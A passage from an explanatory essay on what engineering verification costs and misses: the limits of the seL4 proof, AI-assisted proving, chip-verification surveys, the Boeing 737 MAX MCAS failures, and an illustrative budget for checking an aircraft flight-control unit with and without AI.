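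The proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the project lists what this leaves out:

- about 340 lines written directly in the processor's own instructions
- about 1,200 lines that start the system up
- faults in the hardware, and devices that write to memory without going through the processor
- secrets that leak through how long an operation takes.

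*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) adds that complex parts such as memory management lie outside the kernel, so the proof doesn't cover them. A company that built its flight software on seL4 would still have to check that software.

AI is making this kind of proof much cheaper, as it has with proofs in Lean. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model that proved 52% of 660 important seL4 theorems on its own, compared with 27% in the best earlier result they cite. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software and prove properties of it, with 20 to 40 times less spending on supervision than comparable work by hand. At that rate, 6 person-years would become two to four person-months.

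That estimate is generous, because for most of Philipp's code the proofs showed only that the program wouldn't hit errors such as reading outside its memory. A program can be free of those errors and still move the elevators the wrong way. The prover missed some defects, and Philipp needed tests with known answers, trials with other software, or human reviewers to deal with them.

According to talks listed for the seL4 Summit (2026), certification schemes still don't require formal proof in any meaningful way, partly because too few people and tools can supply it. A draft European standard for operating systems didn't mention it until an seL4 developer proposed three additions, which the drafters have accepted. Without these additions, the maker of a proved system would have had to pay for weaker checks as well.

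### What surveys of chip design measure

Chip design is the one branch of engineering with long-running figures on how much teams check their designs and how often a design works the first time. Teams do most of their checking before manufacturing, because a mistake in a finished chip can't be patched the way a software bug can.

Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, the latest of its surveys with the Wilson Research Group, covers 604 participants, 320 of whom work on custom chips. Verification takes about half of project time, and most projects are late. Siemens reports that only 5% of the chip group said their first manufactured version was good enough for production, compared with 14.4% in 2024. If all 320 answered, that is 16 projects, and the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8% from sampling error alone. The survey also drew heavily on makers of processors and AI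 accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens changed how it recruits participants in 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are less reliable.

Staffing figures from an earlier edition suggest why checking takes so long. SemiWiki reports that processor projects had about five verification engineers for every design engineer, and that the designers also spent about half their time on verification. Teams spent 47% of verification time on debugging (working out why a test failed), so a budget that covers only running tests would leave out nearly half the work.

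These figures don't show that half the effort on every design should go to checking. A second version of a chip is expensive, but it usually means engineers found a problem in the prototype before customers did. If another version would cost $20 million, extra verification that cuts the chance of needing it from 95% to 85% is worth up to $2 million, whatever share of the project's budget that is.

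Faults that survive checking are often ones that no single check was designed to find. Foster (2022), who leads the surveys, found that design errors were the main cause of functional flaws, and that wrong, changing or incomplete specifications were a common complaint. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a product can fail when its parts interact in real use, even if each block of the chip is correct and every formal check passes. Some of the assumptions behind those interactions are not written down until the chip arrives. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in first-silicon success up to 2024 was especially large among firms that used to buy chips and now design their own.

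AI-designed hardware has had to pass the same kinds of check. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve agent had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and that the change had to pass verification before it went into an upcoming chip. A rewrite like this is the easiest kind of design to check, because the old circuit is an exact specification. Testing every possible input to a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers would take 585 years at a billion a second, but a formal comparison with the old circuit can cover them all. A Princeton-led team that used AI to lay out wireless circuits had no such reference, and people found the layouts hard to interpret, so the team manufactured circuits and measured them.

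Engineers also use AI for verification. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of survey participants used AI or machine learning beyond pilot projects, mainly for debugging and writing tests, but only 9.0% had built it broadly into their whole process. The survey counts older machine-learning methods as well as current models. First-version success fell as AI use spread, but designs also got harder, so we can't tell from the figures whether AI helped.

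### When the producer checks its own assumptions

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the air. In both crashes, a single sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds, so it classed the failure in normal flight as "major", not catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted movement, but not the sensor fault that would cause it. On the real flights, that fault also shook the pilots' controls and set off warnings about speed and altitude, and the crews didn't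 react as Boeing had assumed.

A small error in such an assumption has a large effect. Aviation rules allow a major failure once in 100,000 flight hours. If 5% of crews didn't respond in time, a failure that frequent would cause a catastrophe once in 2 million hours, 500 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the arithmetic of spot checks, 59 crews would have to pass a realistic trial without a failure even to show that fewer than 5% of crews would respond too late.

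The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. There is a good argument for this arrangement, since the people who know a design best can often check it fastest, and a regulator can't employ enough specialists to redo their work. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the documents Boeing sent to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had made the system about four times as powerful during development, so the earlier safety assessments needed to be reviewed again. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing hadn't told the FAA that one of its test pilots had once taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

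Boeing had many checkers, but they worked from the same assumption about pilots. The parts company would run the same risk if one copy of an AI model designed the unit and another copy checked it. The company should list every assumption about what people will do, and let someone who isn't paid by the design's producer choose how to test it.

### A budget for one design

The budget below is for the flight-control unit. All the costs are illustrative except the cost of the software proof, which applies the smaller of Philipp's two savings to the seL4 estimate of $127 a line for 10,000 lines.

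| Step | Without AI | With AI | Needs physical tests or people in a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and hazard analysis | $400,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Independent recalculation | $200,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Software proof | $1,270,000 | $64,000 | No |
| Simulation | $300,000 | $60,000 | No |
| Measurements to validate the simulation | $500,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Trials with pilots | $300,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
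| Prototype tests on the ground and in flight | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 | Yes |
| Independent review for approval | $600,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Monitoring in service | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | Partly |
| Total | $7,570,000 | $5,544,000 | |

AI cuts the cost of recalculation, proof and simulation by almost 92%, but the total falls by only 27%. The share of the budget spent on the three steps that depend entirely on physical tests or pilots grows from half to 69%. Even if everything else were free, the company would spend $3.8 million on them. AI may also save less on the proof than the table shows, because an engineer has to confirm that the formal specification describes the right behaviour.

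The total is more than 90 times the price of the design, but it is small compared with the expected loss. If the unchecked unit has a 5% chance of having a fault that would bring down an aircraft, and the accident would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $50 million. For the passenger screens, the company could drop the proof and the trials with pilots, and test a prototype mainly to make sure it doesn't overheat or interfere with other equipment.

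For the flight-control unit, the company should spend some of the $2 million that AI saves on more trials with pilots. At $300,000, they are the cheapest physical check, and computing cannot show how a crew will react when several alarms go off at once.
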